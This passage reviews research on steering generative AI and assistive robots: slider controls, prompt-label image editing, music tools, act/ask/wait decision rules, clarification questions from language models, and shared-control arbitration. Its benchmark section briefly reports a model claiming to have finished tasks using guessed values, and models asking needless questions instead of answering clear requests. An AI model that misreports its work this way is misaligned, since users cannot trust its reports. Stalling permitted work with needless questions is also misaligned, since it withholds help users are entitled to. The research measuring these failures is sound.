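All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. *DimSteer* attributes this to the difference between recognition and recall. People often find it easier to recognize an option than to think of it themselves, which is one reason menus are easier to use than typed commands. On this view, the participants already had these preferences and the sliders helped them notice them. Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests another possibility, that they formed the preferences only when the sliders prompted them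 to.

The sliders helped some participants name an intention they already had, but seem to have suggested one to another participant. Participants had to state what they wanted to change before they saw any sliders. One wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and then recognised Formality as "what I meant". Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, lacked a word for this, and was pleased to find a slider called Dissonance. A third was "a little confused as to what to ask" and picked Vividness and Sensory from the sliders on offer.

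Other evidence suggests that people could have thought of more of these changes than the 15 out of 16 implies. In a follow-up, eight new participants saw the labels for the four shared tasks and said they would have thought of 52% of them unaided. They may have overestimated, since an idea can seem obvious once someone has seen it. An earlier test of the same discovery method avoided this problem by asking eight people to name the sliders they wanted for 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two directions matched something they had requested. Part of the discrepancy may be because the original question asked about all the changes at once, so a participant who would have thought of half of them could reasonably disagree.

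The follow-up also included labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot that was given only the writing task. Participants judged 84% of these useful, compared with 81% of the labels from the 30 drafts. If people find most sensible labels useful, their approval of a slider is weak evidence that it uncovered something they already wanted. A stronger test would score the final drafts against the intentions participants stated before they saw the sliders. The researchers had collected those statements but judged success by participants' own ratings and left blind evaluation of the drafts to future work.

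These sliders reflect how the model's drafts happen to differ. If the manager cares most about crediting the Lisbon team, but the 30 drafts hardly differ in that respect, she will get no slider for it and may spend her time adjusting the enthusiasm instead.

### Changing one part of a picture

People who edit pictures usually know which part they want to change. The standard tool for this is inpainting, in which the user marks a region and describes what should go there, and the model redraws only that region. *GenTune* reports interviews with ten designers of scenery for games and films, many of whom complained that the redrawn region had the wrong lighting, style or proportions.

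The developers' alternative is to change the words responsible for an object and redraw the whole picture. Those words can be hard to find because designers often type a short request and let a language model expand it into a long description. To find them, the tool first extracts object names, such as "vintage cars", from the description. When the designer clicks on a car, an image model traces its outline and the tool darkens everything else. Another model, which compares pictures with text, then ranks the object names by how well they fit the bright part.

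The designer picks the right label and types an instruction, for instance to replace the cars with a tram. A language model edits only the matching words in the description, and the image model redraws the scene from the same seed, which helps keep the rest of the picture similar. In one edit, the new picture also had overhead wires for the tram, which the designer hadn't asked for but was glad to have.

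Fifteen professional designers and five students compared the tool with a version that had chat-based editing and ordinary inpainting but no labels. They made four changes to a picture with each version, following instructions like those a client might give. On average, they took 9.2 minutes and needed 5.3 attempts with the labels, compared with 12.5 minutes and 6.8 attempts without them. They also rated the tool with labels 1.2 points higher for effective refinement on a 7-point scale.

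Redrawing the whole picture also caused unwanted changes. One designer tried to replace a single blackboard with a painting, but the label referred to all the blackboards, so every one became a painting. Another added a straw rope to a shrine, and the gate disappeared. During a three-day trial at two studios, a designer generated more than 20 images while trying to add a giant robot to a layout the client had already approved, because adding it through the prompt altered too much of the structure.

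The tool also offers inpainting, which the designers chose for 33 of the 80 changes they made with the tool in the main comparison. But a later redraw of the whole picture can wipe out an inpainted patch, so the designers learned to make broad changes first. Whether inpainting or redrawing is better depends on how much of the picture is already settled. Early in a project, a designer may not mind if a building moves slightly, but one participant said that clients often insist that the rest of the picture stay the same.

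The time taken and the number of attempts are useful measures of effort, but the evidence about picture quality comes from the designers' own ratings. Nine of the 20 designers had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. *GenTune* suggests that outside experts should judge the results in future. The instructions were fixed in advance, so such experts could have counted how many instructions each picture followed.

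### What the user's own adjustments add

*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) reports a study that tries to separate any benefit of the user's steering from any benefit of the machine's suggestions. Comparing a whole tool with ordinary prompting does not separate the two.

Fifty people each brought a real task to the AI model they normally used. They first submitted a one-sentence request, then a detailed prompt that an AI platform had written from that sentence. The detailed prompt covered eight points, such as purpose, audience, level of detail and tone. Finally, they adjusted this prompt and submitted it again. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 out of 5 with the single sentence to 3.66 with the AI-written prompt and 4.04 after the adjustments. The users' own changes added only the final 0.38 points.

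Even that figure is hard to interpret, because everyone went through the three rounds in the same order. By the final round, they had seen two answers to their request, which could have helped them work out what they wanted. They may also have expected the last version to be the best. Peng calls the fixed order a fundamental limitation and accepts that the study cannot separate the benefit of the prompts from the effects of practice.

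A better design would have randomly assigned half the participants to adjust the prompt and the other half to run it again unchanged. The existing data might allow a rough version of this comparison. Sixteen people said the AI-written prompt needed no changes, while 25 adjusted one or two of its points and nine adjusted more. If satisfaction in the last round rose as much among the 16 as among the others, repetition would be a more likely explanation than the adjustments.

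Peng also created the prompt format and the platform, founded the company behind it, and ran the study alone. Peng discloses this in the paper, along with the fact that no independent party was involved at any stage. The results could still be right, but satisfaction ratings and a fixed order leave plenty of room for a researcher's hopes to influence the outcome, so the 0.38 is best treated as a reason to run a proper trial.

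In a separate automated test in the same paper, more detailed prompts did not always score higher. A language model scored 3,240 outputs for how well they met the user's likely goal. One-sentence prompts averaged 4.46 out of 5, AI-written prompts with eight points averaged 4.93, and two established templates with five or six points averaged about 4.98. These scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide real differences between the formats, and the model judged the outputs without a goal written independently of the prompts.

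### Music, and a second opinion from listeners

Researchers were testing similar controls on music before chatbots became popular. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, used a model that could complete a piece in four-part harmony from a few notes. Novices found this overwhelming, and one asked, "can it just harmonize one?" The researchers added controls for choosing which voice and which stretch of the piece the model should fill in. They also added sliders from sad to happy and from conventional to surprising, and a slider that made new notes more or less like an example.

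The happy-sad slider worked much like the "funny" slider. It made notes from major or minor chords more likely without ruling out any others, so the result could still fit the surrounding music.

Twenty-one novices composed one piece with these tools and another without them. They rated their control at 5.9 out of 7 with the tools and 3.5 without, and how well they could express their creative goals at 5.5 with the tools and 3.8 without. Their effort ratings did not reliably differ (4.1 with the tools and 4.8 without), apparently because thinking about the controls also took effort. Some novices wanted qualities that had no slider. To get shorter notes, for example, they moved the slider toward "surprising", which worked only some of the time.

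These novices were judging their own music. In *Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021), other people judged the music as well as the composers. Each of the 26 composers got a picture card with keywords for a feeling, such as fear or sadness, and made two short pieces to match it. For one piece, the composer listened to random 15-second phrases and chose the best. For the other, the composer built the phrase from three five-second parts, choosing each from a handful of options and filtering them by qualities such as pitch or speed. The filters only selected from music the model had already generated.

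The composers felt much more in control when they built the piece in parts, with average ratings of 5.0 compared with 2.58. Their ratings of how well the result expressed the card were not significantly higher (5.38 compared with 4.96, p = 0.33). Twenty listeners, who saw the card and heard both pieces, favoured the steered pieces by an average of 0.31 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 meant no preference. Their 520 ratings covered only 26 pairs of pieces, so they are weaker evidence than 520 independent ratings would be. Working in parts also gave composers many more combinations to choose from, which could explain some of the gain independently of the filters.

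Steering helped composers convey fear and conflict, but for sadness and curiosity it did no better than choosing among random phrases. The model tended to write calm, coherent music, so composers could find something sad without steering but needed it to get something frightening. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where models made larger errors on requests that went against their tendencies.

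The disagreement between composers and listeners suggests that self-ratings can be too low or too high. The writers who used the sliders from the 30 drafts may have produced better-matched texts without noticing, and the scenery designers may have been happy with pictures that an art director would reject. Studies of these tools are small, with 12 to 50 users each, and most rely on users' reports about their own work. Only Zhang and colleagues and the later music study set goals in advance and had other people judge the results. Both found that finer control brought the result modestly closer to the goal, while users felt far more in control.

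## When a system should act, ask or wait

Sliders and selectable regions do nothing until someone uses them. A system can also take the initiative, either by doing what it guesses the user wants or by asking her. Horvitz's scheduling assistant, LookOut, had to act, ask or wait each time a user opened an email. A wrong guess would give her something to undo, and a needless question would interrupt her, but a system that always waited would save her no work.

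### Comparing the options

Horvitz derived a rule from p, the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. Each option gets two utilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for her. One applies if she has the goal and the other if she doesn't. An option's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

expected utility = p × (utility if she has the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility if she does not)

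Horvitz drew the rule as a graph without fixed numbers, but some made-up values show how it works:

| Option | Utility if she wants a meeting | Utility if she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7p |

Acting, by opening the calendar, is best if the user wants a meeting, but if she doesn't, the calendar covers her email. Asking her first is a minor interruption either way. Waiting is best if she doesn't want a meeting, and it still has some value if she does, because she can open the calendar herself.

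Each expected utility is a straight line in p, so the best option changes where two lines cross:

- Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38.
- Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

The system should therefore wait when p is below 0.38, ask when p is between 0.38 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78. At p = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.76, compared with 0.60 for acting and 0.58 for waiting.

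A more annoying question narrows the range in which asking is best. If both utilities of asking fall by 0.1, the system should ask only between 0.50 and 0.67. If they fall by more than about 0.17, it should never ask and should switch straight from waiting to acting at about 0.59.

The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. If she is in a hurry, having to open the calendar herself is a bigger nuisance. Lowering the 0.3 in the table to 0.1 to reflect this means the system should start asking at 0.30. If she has a large screen, an unwanted calendar window matters less, and raising the 0 to 0.4 means the system should act from 0.60.

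### How LookOut used the rule

LookOut estimated p from the text of the email using a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut also stored that message as a relevant example for later training.

Users could replace the default utilities with their own or set the two thresholds. This gave them precise control over how readily the assistant stepped in, which is different from control over any one calendar entry.

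A system can guess correctly what the user wants and still step in too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several people read a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited longer when the email was long. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud. If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

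Horvitz's paper explains the design in detail but does not report a trial of whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings.

### When the probability or the costs are wrong

The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that users want a meeting for about 80% of the emails to which LookOut gives a p of 0.8. If LookOut gives 0.85 to a group of emails for which the true figure is 0.6, it will act when it should ask. Acting then has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.76 for asking. But an estimate of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8 does no harm, because acting is the right choice at both values.

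Wrong estimates of what each outcome is worth to the user can do as much damage. For someone who hates interruptions, a question might be worth only 0.5 if she wants a meeting and 0.4 if she doesn't. At p = 0.6, a system that used the table's values would still ask. The question would be worth 0.46 to her, less than if the system had either acted or waited.

These errors can be hard to detect. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, notes that users reject bad suggestions but usually give no sign of whether they wanted help when the system stayed silent. LookOut partly avoided this problem because people who wanted the calendar opened it themselves.

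A fixed confidence threshold also fails when the stakes vary. Suppose a manager tells an agent to send an announcement "to the team", and the agent is 70% sure that she means the Lisbon team and not the whole department. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, sending it to Lisbon is worth 0.7 on average. Asking first would guarantee a value of 1, so the agent should ask if interrupting her loses less than 0.3 of that value. If the announcement is confidential and a wrong guess is worth −2, guessing is worth only 0.1 on average, so the agent should ask if the interruption loses less than 0.9, even though it is as confident as before.

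In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language-model agents. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best confidence thresholds the researchers found by manual tuning. It still needs a figure for how much a question burdens the user.

Asking is also pointless if the user can't supply a useful answer. A manager who has not yet formed a view on the tone of her announcement, for example, may be as uncertain as the agent. Similarly, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system should pass a decision to an expert only where the expert's expected loss, plus any loss from asking, is lower than the system's own, rather than wherever the system is most uncertain.

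The case for asking is weaker when the manager can easily correct a mistake, such as a wrong calendar entry, than when she can't, as with a sent email. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that takes this into account by counting what it could learn from the user's corrections after it acts. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit, so even an agent that is 99% sure the manager wants to publish must get her authorisation.

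### Choosing which question to ask

Someone who wants a picture may leave dozens of details open, and a system can't ask about them all. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a tool that scores each possible question and asks the one with the highest score:

score = importance of the feature × uncertainty about the answer

The uncertainty is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the user would choose option s. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely.

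Suppose someone wants an app icon for a hiking club. If mountains, boots, backpacks and trails are equally likely as the main subject, the entropy is 2 bits. Multiplying that by an importance of 0.9 gives the question a score of 1.8. Four equally likely background textures have the same entropy, but an importance of 0.2 reduces the score to 0.4. The choice between a drawing and a photograph may matter as much as the subject, but if the tool gives one answer a 95% probability, that question scores only 0.26, so the tool asks about the subject.

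The probabilities come from a language model, which generates many complete descriptions of what the user might want, all consistent with her answers so far. The tool shows each option as an example image, and the user clicks one or chooses "Other" and types an answer. She can also edit the list of requirements directly. The formula has no term for the burden a question places on the user, so it ranks the questions but doesn't determine when to stop asking. The user ends the questions by pressing a button to generate the picture.

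Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people online and gave each of them one of eight design tasks, such as a poster or a room interior. Participants chose their own idea and worked on it for up to 15 minutes. Half used the tool, and the other half wrote and edited ordinary prompts.

The tool averaged 4.91 out of 7 on a scale for how well it helped people clarify their intentions and judge the result, compared with 3.88 for ordinary prompting. It also scored significantly higher on the other three scales, which covered knowing how to get a good result, giving instructions and envisioning the outcome overall. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

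People using the tool generated 4.88 images on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for the others. But they also answered about 11 questions each, so generating fewer images does not mean they did less work.

All the ratings came from the participants, and nobody recorded their ideas beforehand, so the study shows only that people felt better understood.

A separate test used fixed goals, though a language model played the user. On 29 professional design tasks, questions chosen with the scoring formula raised the average similarity to the target from 0.554 to 0.621. Questions that another language model chose without the formula raised it to 0.611. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking sensible questions rather than from the formula, although the formula's questions brought the picture closer to the target sooner.

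### Showing users how the system understood them

A system can also show users its whole interpretation and let them correct it. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a graphic design tool that reads a short brief and some reference images, then produces a concept graph of design decisions about mood, colours, lettering and so on. Links between the decisions give reasons, for example that bold outlines suit a cartoon style. Users can edit, delete or lock each decision. The tool also asks open questions about topics they haven't yet mentioned.

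The researchers first tested whether the graph captured what people wanted. Participants wrote briefs, chose reference images and listed the features they wanted before the tool generated anything. The tool didn't see these lists. Across 280 design ideas, participants rated how well the graph matched their idea at an average of 4.22 out of 5.

However, the graph did not improve the finished designs. Designs made from it averaged 3.98 for overall match, compared with 4.02 for designs made directly from the brief and images, and the two were statistically equivalent to within 0.15 points. People could not edit the graph in this test. The result suggests that an accurate interpretation is not enough to improve a design if the image model fails to carry it out or would have produced a similar design anyway.

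The lists also show why a system might need to ask. About 16% of the features people wanted were unrelated to their brief, contradicted it or were only weakly implied by it, so even a very capable system could not reliably infer them from the text.

In the second study, people could edit the graph and answer the questions. The researchers recruited 32 people, excluded one, and compared the tool with an ordinary chat interface. Each person used one of the two for up to 15 minutes on a design of their own. Those with the graph agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to get the best design (3.88 compared with 3.07). The other differences were not significant. One significant result among several comparisons in a small study is weak evidence of a better match.

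The interviews were more favourable. One participant said that after answering the questions, "my intentions got crisper and clearer and narrower". But two participants found the number of editable decisions overwhelming, and one of them went back to the chat box.

### Training models to ask

Chatbots often answer immediately because standard training methods reward each reply on its own, and a plausible full answer usually looks more helpful than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies based on how the rest of the conversation turned out.

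For each possible reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The researchers then scored the whole conversation:

reward = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

The reward for the original reply was the average score over several simulated continuations. A question that achieves nothing by itself can therefore earn a high reward if the answer leads to a better result. In one coding example, the original model wrote a program that discarded common words from a text, although the simulated user hadn't asked for that. The trained model asked about such details before writing any code.

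Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 online workers, who wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. Each person worked with the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original.

Telling the model to ask questions worked less well. People spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the instructed one, which often asked needless questions. One person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that instructions led models to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to be useful.

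The writing study probably made conversation look more valuable than it often is. Participants started with only a rough idea and had to continue for at least eight turns, so someone who liked the first draft could not stop there. They also judged their own documents.

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original. But it also failed to answer directly in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If 10 requests in 100 were ambiguous, at these rates the trained model would ask about four more useful questions than the original and 16 more needless ones.

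Later methods may make this trade-off less severe. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, clear and vague. Some of the comparison methods asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they chose when to ask.

### Do leading models ask when they should?

Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise an ambiguous request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. When they were simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because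 many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous.

Newer models ask more often, but their rates vary widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on incomplete workplace tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *MultiVerse* (November 2026) found higher rates on tasks with missing information, from 48% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96% for OpenAI's Astra. The two papers used different tasks, so comparing their figures does not directly measure progress.

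A model that often asks questions doesn't always ask the right ones. *MultiVerse* reviewed 30 of Claude Fable 5's first messages to the user and found that 22 asked for the missing information. The others did not, and in some of them the model reported that it had finished the task using a guessed value. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything.

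Overall success rates can hide these failures. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving NFTs, a kind of tradable digital token. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks, but on the 13 that called for clarification, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6. Agents can also succeed by luck. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined 44 successes by two models on ambiguous requests and found that in 38 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least two were still plausible. A user would be satisfied with those results but could not rely on the agent to guess correctly next time.

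Forcing a model to ask does not solve the problem. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on 74 computer tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email. A language model playing one of 44 users restated each task in that person's words and sometimes left out requirements. On average, the nine models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions but only 44% with the restated ones.

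The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the restated tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%. When the original instructions were complete, the rule lowered its score on tasks that required an action from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users replied with constraints that were not in the task. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the scoring, which would penalise an agent for obeying a new constraint.

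Real people might also answer differently than simulated users. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier and gave more complete information at the start. Agents that work with real users may therefore have more missing information to ask about.

### Can questions replace direct control?

If a system asked good enough questions, users might not need sliders or editing tools, and two studies offer some evidence for this. In the earlier experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people came closer to a target picture by choosing between images than by rewriting prompts. In Wen and colleagues' study, people pursued their own ideas, and several said the tool's questions drew their attention to details they had overlooked. One said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that".

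But that person may have formed the preference because the tool asked. A question about lighting can lead the user to think that lighting matters, and four example images can lead her to think that one of them is a good answer. People using Wen and colleagues' tool chose "Other" for only 4.6% of their answers. Either the options covered almost everything they wanted, or clicking a picture was easier than describing something else. Some participants did feel constrained by the options. ToMigo's open questions are less restrictive, but they require the user to describe what she wants in her own words.

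Ordinary results can influence people too. One person in the ToMigo study who used only the chat interface had planned a picture of a bar on a beach. After seeing the first image, they decided the bar looked unrealistic and accepted the system's version. Open questions therefore have only a relative advantage, since any system that shows people something may change what they want.

A more serious problem is that the system may never ask about an unusual preference. Suppose the manager wants the Lisbon team to get the credit, but the system is 98% sure that she wants to thank head office. Under Wen and colleagues' formula, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, so almost any other question will score higher. The more confident the system is in a wrong guess, the less likely it is to ask about it. The manager therefore needs a way to correct the guess without being asked, such as an editable list of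 requirements.

Someone who knows exactly what she wants gains little from questions. If the manager wants to change "launch" to "pilot" in the second sentence, she can do it faster than she can answer a question about it. Questions also can't help when the system has the right information but uses it badly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, restating the task sometimes lowered the score. In 60% of those cases, the agents had acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Only 17% were due solely to requirements the user never mentioned. More questions could help with these omissions, but the errors in the 60% need better execution or a way to correct the result.

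The user studies do not directly test whether questions can replace direct editing, because both image tools combined the two. In Wen and colleagues' study, 13% of the actions people took were additions or changes to the list of requirements, and some users still wanted finer control after answering the questions. A direct test would randomly assign people to get questions, editing tools or both. It would need to include people with precise goals and people with vague ones, since questions are likely to help people with vague goals much more.

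## Combining a person's commands with a robot's

A robot arm reaching for a mug has less time than a writing tool to stop and ask its user a question. In shared control, the person and the software both send commands many times a second. The person can push the joystick at any moment, but how much each push counts depends on the arbitration rule, which combines the two sets of commands.

### From the joystick to the arm

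A robot arm can usually move its hand forward, sideways and up, and rotate it in three ways. A joystick has only two or three axes, so the user controls some of these six movements at a time and switches modes to control the others. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a setup with four modes for people who can't twist a joystick. To pick up a mug, a user might move the hand sideways in one mode, lower it in another and tilt it in a third.

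Software that can find a good path to the mug could save her much of this work. The usual way to combine its commands with hers is a weighted average:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the user has full manual control, which roboticists call teleoperation, and at 1 the robot works alone. Suppose the user steers the robot's hand right at 10 centimetres a second while the robot's own command is to move it forward at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the hand moves diagonally, 5 centimetres right and 5 forward each second. With α at 0.8, it moves 2 centimetres right and 8 forward, so the user's command changes its course much less.

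Averaging a person's command with a robot's can produce a bad command even when both are good. If a vase stands in front of the robot's hand, the user might steer around it to the right while the robot steers left, and the average would send the hand into the vase. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAPS* that collisions like this can happen in their system, which combines a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot model.

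### Setting the weight

The simplest rule keeps α fixed, at 0.5 for example. The robot then has the same influence whether its guess about the user's goal is good or bad. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed tying α to confidence in that guess instead. For the experiment in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, also from 2012, they defined confidence by distance:

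confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted target, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 centimetres, confidence is 0.2 at 40 centimetres and 0.8 at 10 centimetres.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways of turning confidence into α. "Timid" assistance grew with confidence but never took control away completely. "Aggressive" assistance took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students steered a robot with their arm movements toward the farther of two objects. The robot's commands led to that object in half the tasks, and in the other half to whichever object was nearest, which at first was the wrong one.

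When the task was hard and the robot had identified the right object, all eight students were faster with aggressive assistance and preferred it. When the robot had identified the wrong object, they clearly preferred timid assistance because its mistakes were easier to handle. Students disagreed about which was better when the task was easy and the robot had identified the right object. Some accepted being slightly slower with timid assistance because they felt more in control.

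Over all the tasks, aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer than timid, a large difference given that the average task took about 28 seconds. The students also said they stopped trusting the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot go wrong. They could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right the next time.

Distance is a crude measure of confidence, because a hand on its way to a box may pass close to a mug. Gopinath and colleagues added a second ingredient, how well the user's command matches the one the robot would give for that target. Zhou and colleagues do not estimate the user's goal at all. Their agreement rule sets α from the angle θ between the two commands:

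α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

| Angle between the commands | Weight of the robot's command (α) | Weight of the user's command |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 45° | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 135° | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| 180° (opposite directions) | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The agreement rule prevents a stall that a fixed weight can cause. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to the wrong plate and the user pulls back just as hard. With α fixed at 0.5, the two commands cancel and the arm stalls. Under the rule, α drops to about 0.002, and the arm follows the user at more than 99% of the speed she asked for.

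This formula lets the user reject what the robot is doing, but it makes small corrections difficult. If she wants the hand to go slightly to the left of the robot's path and pushes at 45 degrees to it, her command has a weight of only 0.014. She has to push at a right angle for her command to count as much as the robot's.

### Combined control in practice

Zhou and colleagues tested three rules with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Under all three, the model had full control whenever the user left the joystick alone. When she moved it, the takeover rule gave her full control (α = 0), the blending rule fixed α at 0.5, and the agreement rule used the formula above.

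The gripper needed separate treatment because leaving it half open can't resolve a conflict between a command to open it and a command to close it. The user could open or close it, and the model could not immediately reverse her choice. On the real robot, her setting held for five seconds.

Fourteen people used the system in simulation to put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They tried each task three times with each rule and three times with manual control, without knowing which method was active. The workload scores below are NASA-TLX ratings from 0 to 100.

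| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: time under human control | Simulation: workload | Real arm: success | Real arm: time under human control | Real arm: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 0% | – | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Manual control | 44.0% | 100% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |
| Blending, α = 0.5 | 44.0% | 46.5% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
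| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 42.9% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules beat both the robot alone and manual control, and people steered for less than half the time. Successful attempts took 34 to 38 seconds on average, compared with 42 for manual control. These results count against the idea that the finest control brings the closest match to the goal, because people failed almost two times in three when they directed every movement manually.

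In simulation, equal blending succeeded no more often than manual control and did not reduce workload. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required the user to keep pushing in the opposite direction from the model, which is the stalling problem. Only the agreement rule reliably beat manual control in simulation; the takeover rule's advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

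Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm even though it doesn't mix commands. The user has either complete control or none, but unlike when the robot works alone, she can step in at any moment. The study did not test whether the differences among the three rules could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that a smooth mixture is essential. When people ranked the methods for the real arm, takeover got six of the 13 first-place votes, blending four, the agreement rule three and manual control none.

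The robot's own success rate of 8.3% comes from simulated tasks with objects or instructions that differed from the model's training. The researchers chose these tasks to study how people rescue the robot. On CALVIN, a different simulated test, the same kind of model completed 91.3% of subtasks alone and 94.9% with the agreement rule, and the person had to steer only 14% of the time. Combined control can therefore add much less when the robot already does the task well.

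Novices got closer to the goal with the robot's help, while experts mainly saved time. In separate tests on ten of the altered simulated tasks, experts succeeded in 98.8% of attempts by hand and 92.6% to 97.4% under the three rules. Manual control took them 46 seconds on average, while combined control took 11 to 13.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Confidence-based blending offers little help while the robot is unsure which object the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a method that can help from the start because it considers every possible goal.

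The method first estimates how likely each goal is. It assumes that people steer fairly efficiently, so a push that leads away from an object makes that object less likely to be the target. Suppose a mug and a box are equally likely at first, and a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the mug as from someone who wants the box. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants the mug is 75% after one such push and 90% after two.

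Only the joystick commands count as evidence of what the user wants. If the arm's position also counted, the robot could drift toward the mug, treat that movement as a sign that the user wanted the mug, and increase its confidence in a wrong guess.

The method then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that movement)

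In a simplified example, a robot chooses the movement that minimises the expected distance left between its hand and the object the user wants, which is either a mug or a box. Moving straight ahead would leave the hand 30 centimetres from both objects. Moving toward the mug would leave it 28 centimetres from the mug and 36 from the box. If the probability that the user wants the mug is 60%, moving toward it leaves an expected distance of 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 36 = 31.2 centimetres, so moving straight ahead is better. At 90%, the expected distance falls to 28.8 centimetres, so moving toward the mug is better. The two movements are equally good at 75%.

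The robot can therefore make progress toward both objects before it can tell which one the user wants. The method also penalizes the robot for overruling her, by the square of the difference between its movement and the one she commanded. Calculating the best long-term plan would take too much computing, so the method assumes that the true goal will become known after the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to test what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues expect that people would find such test movements frustrating.

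Ten people with experience in robotics used this method and confidence-based blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new method, and noticed that they were. They also used the joysticks less. Yet when asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. On a scale where 1 meant preferring blending and 7 meant preferring the new method, the average was 2.9.

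Neither of these preference results was statistically significant. With ten participants, the study can't establish that users preferred the slower system, but it gives no sign that they preferred the faster one.

People agreed more strongly that they "felt in control" with blending. The difference was smaller when they rated whether the robot did what they wanted. Javdani and colleagues suggest that for some people, the robot moved as they wanted even though they were not directing it. One participant learned to work faster with the new method but still disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

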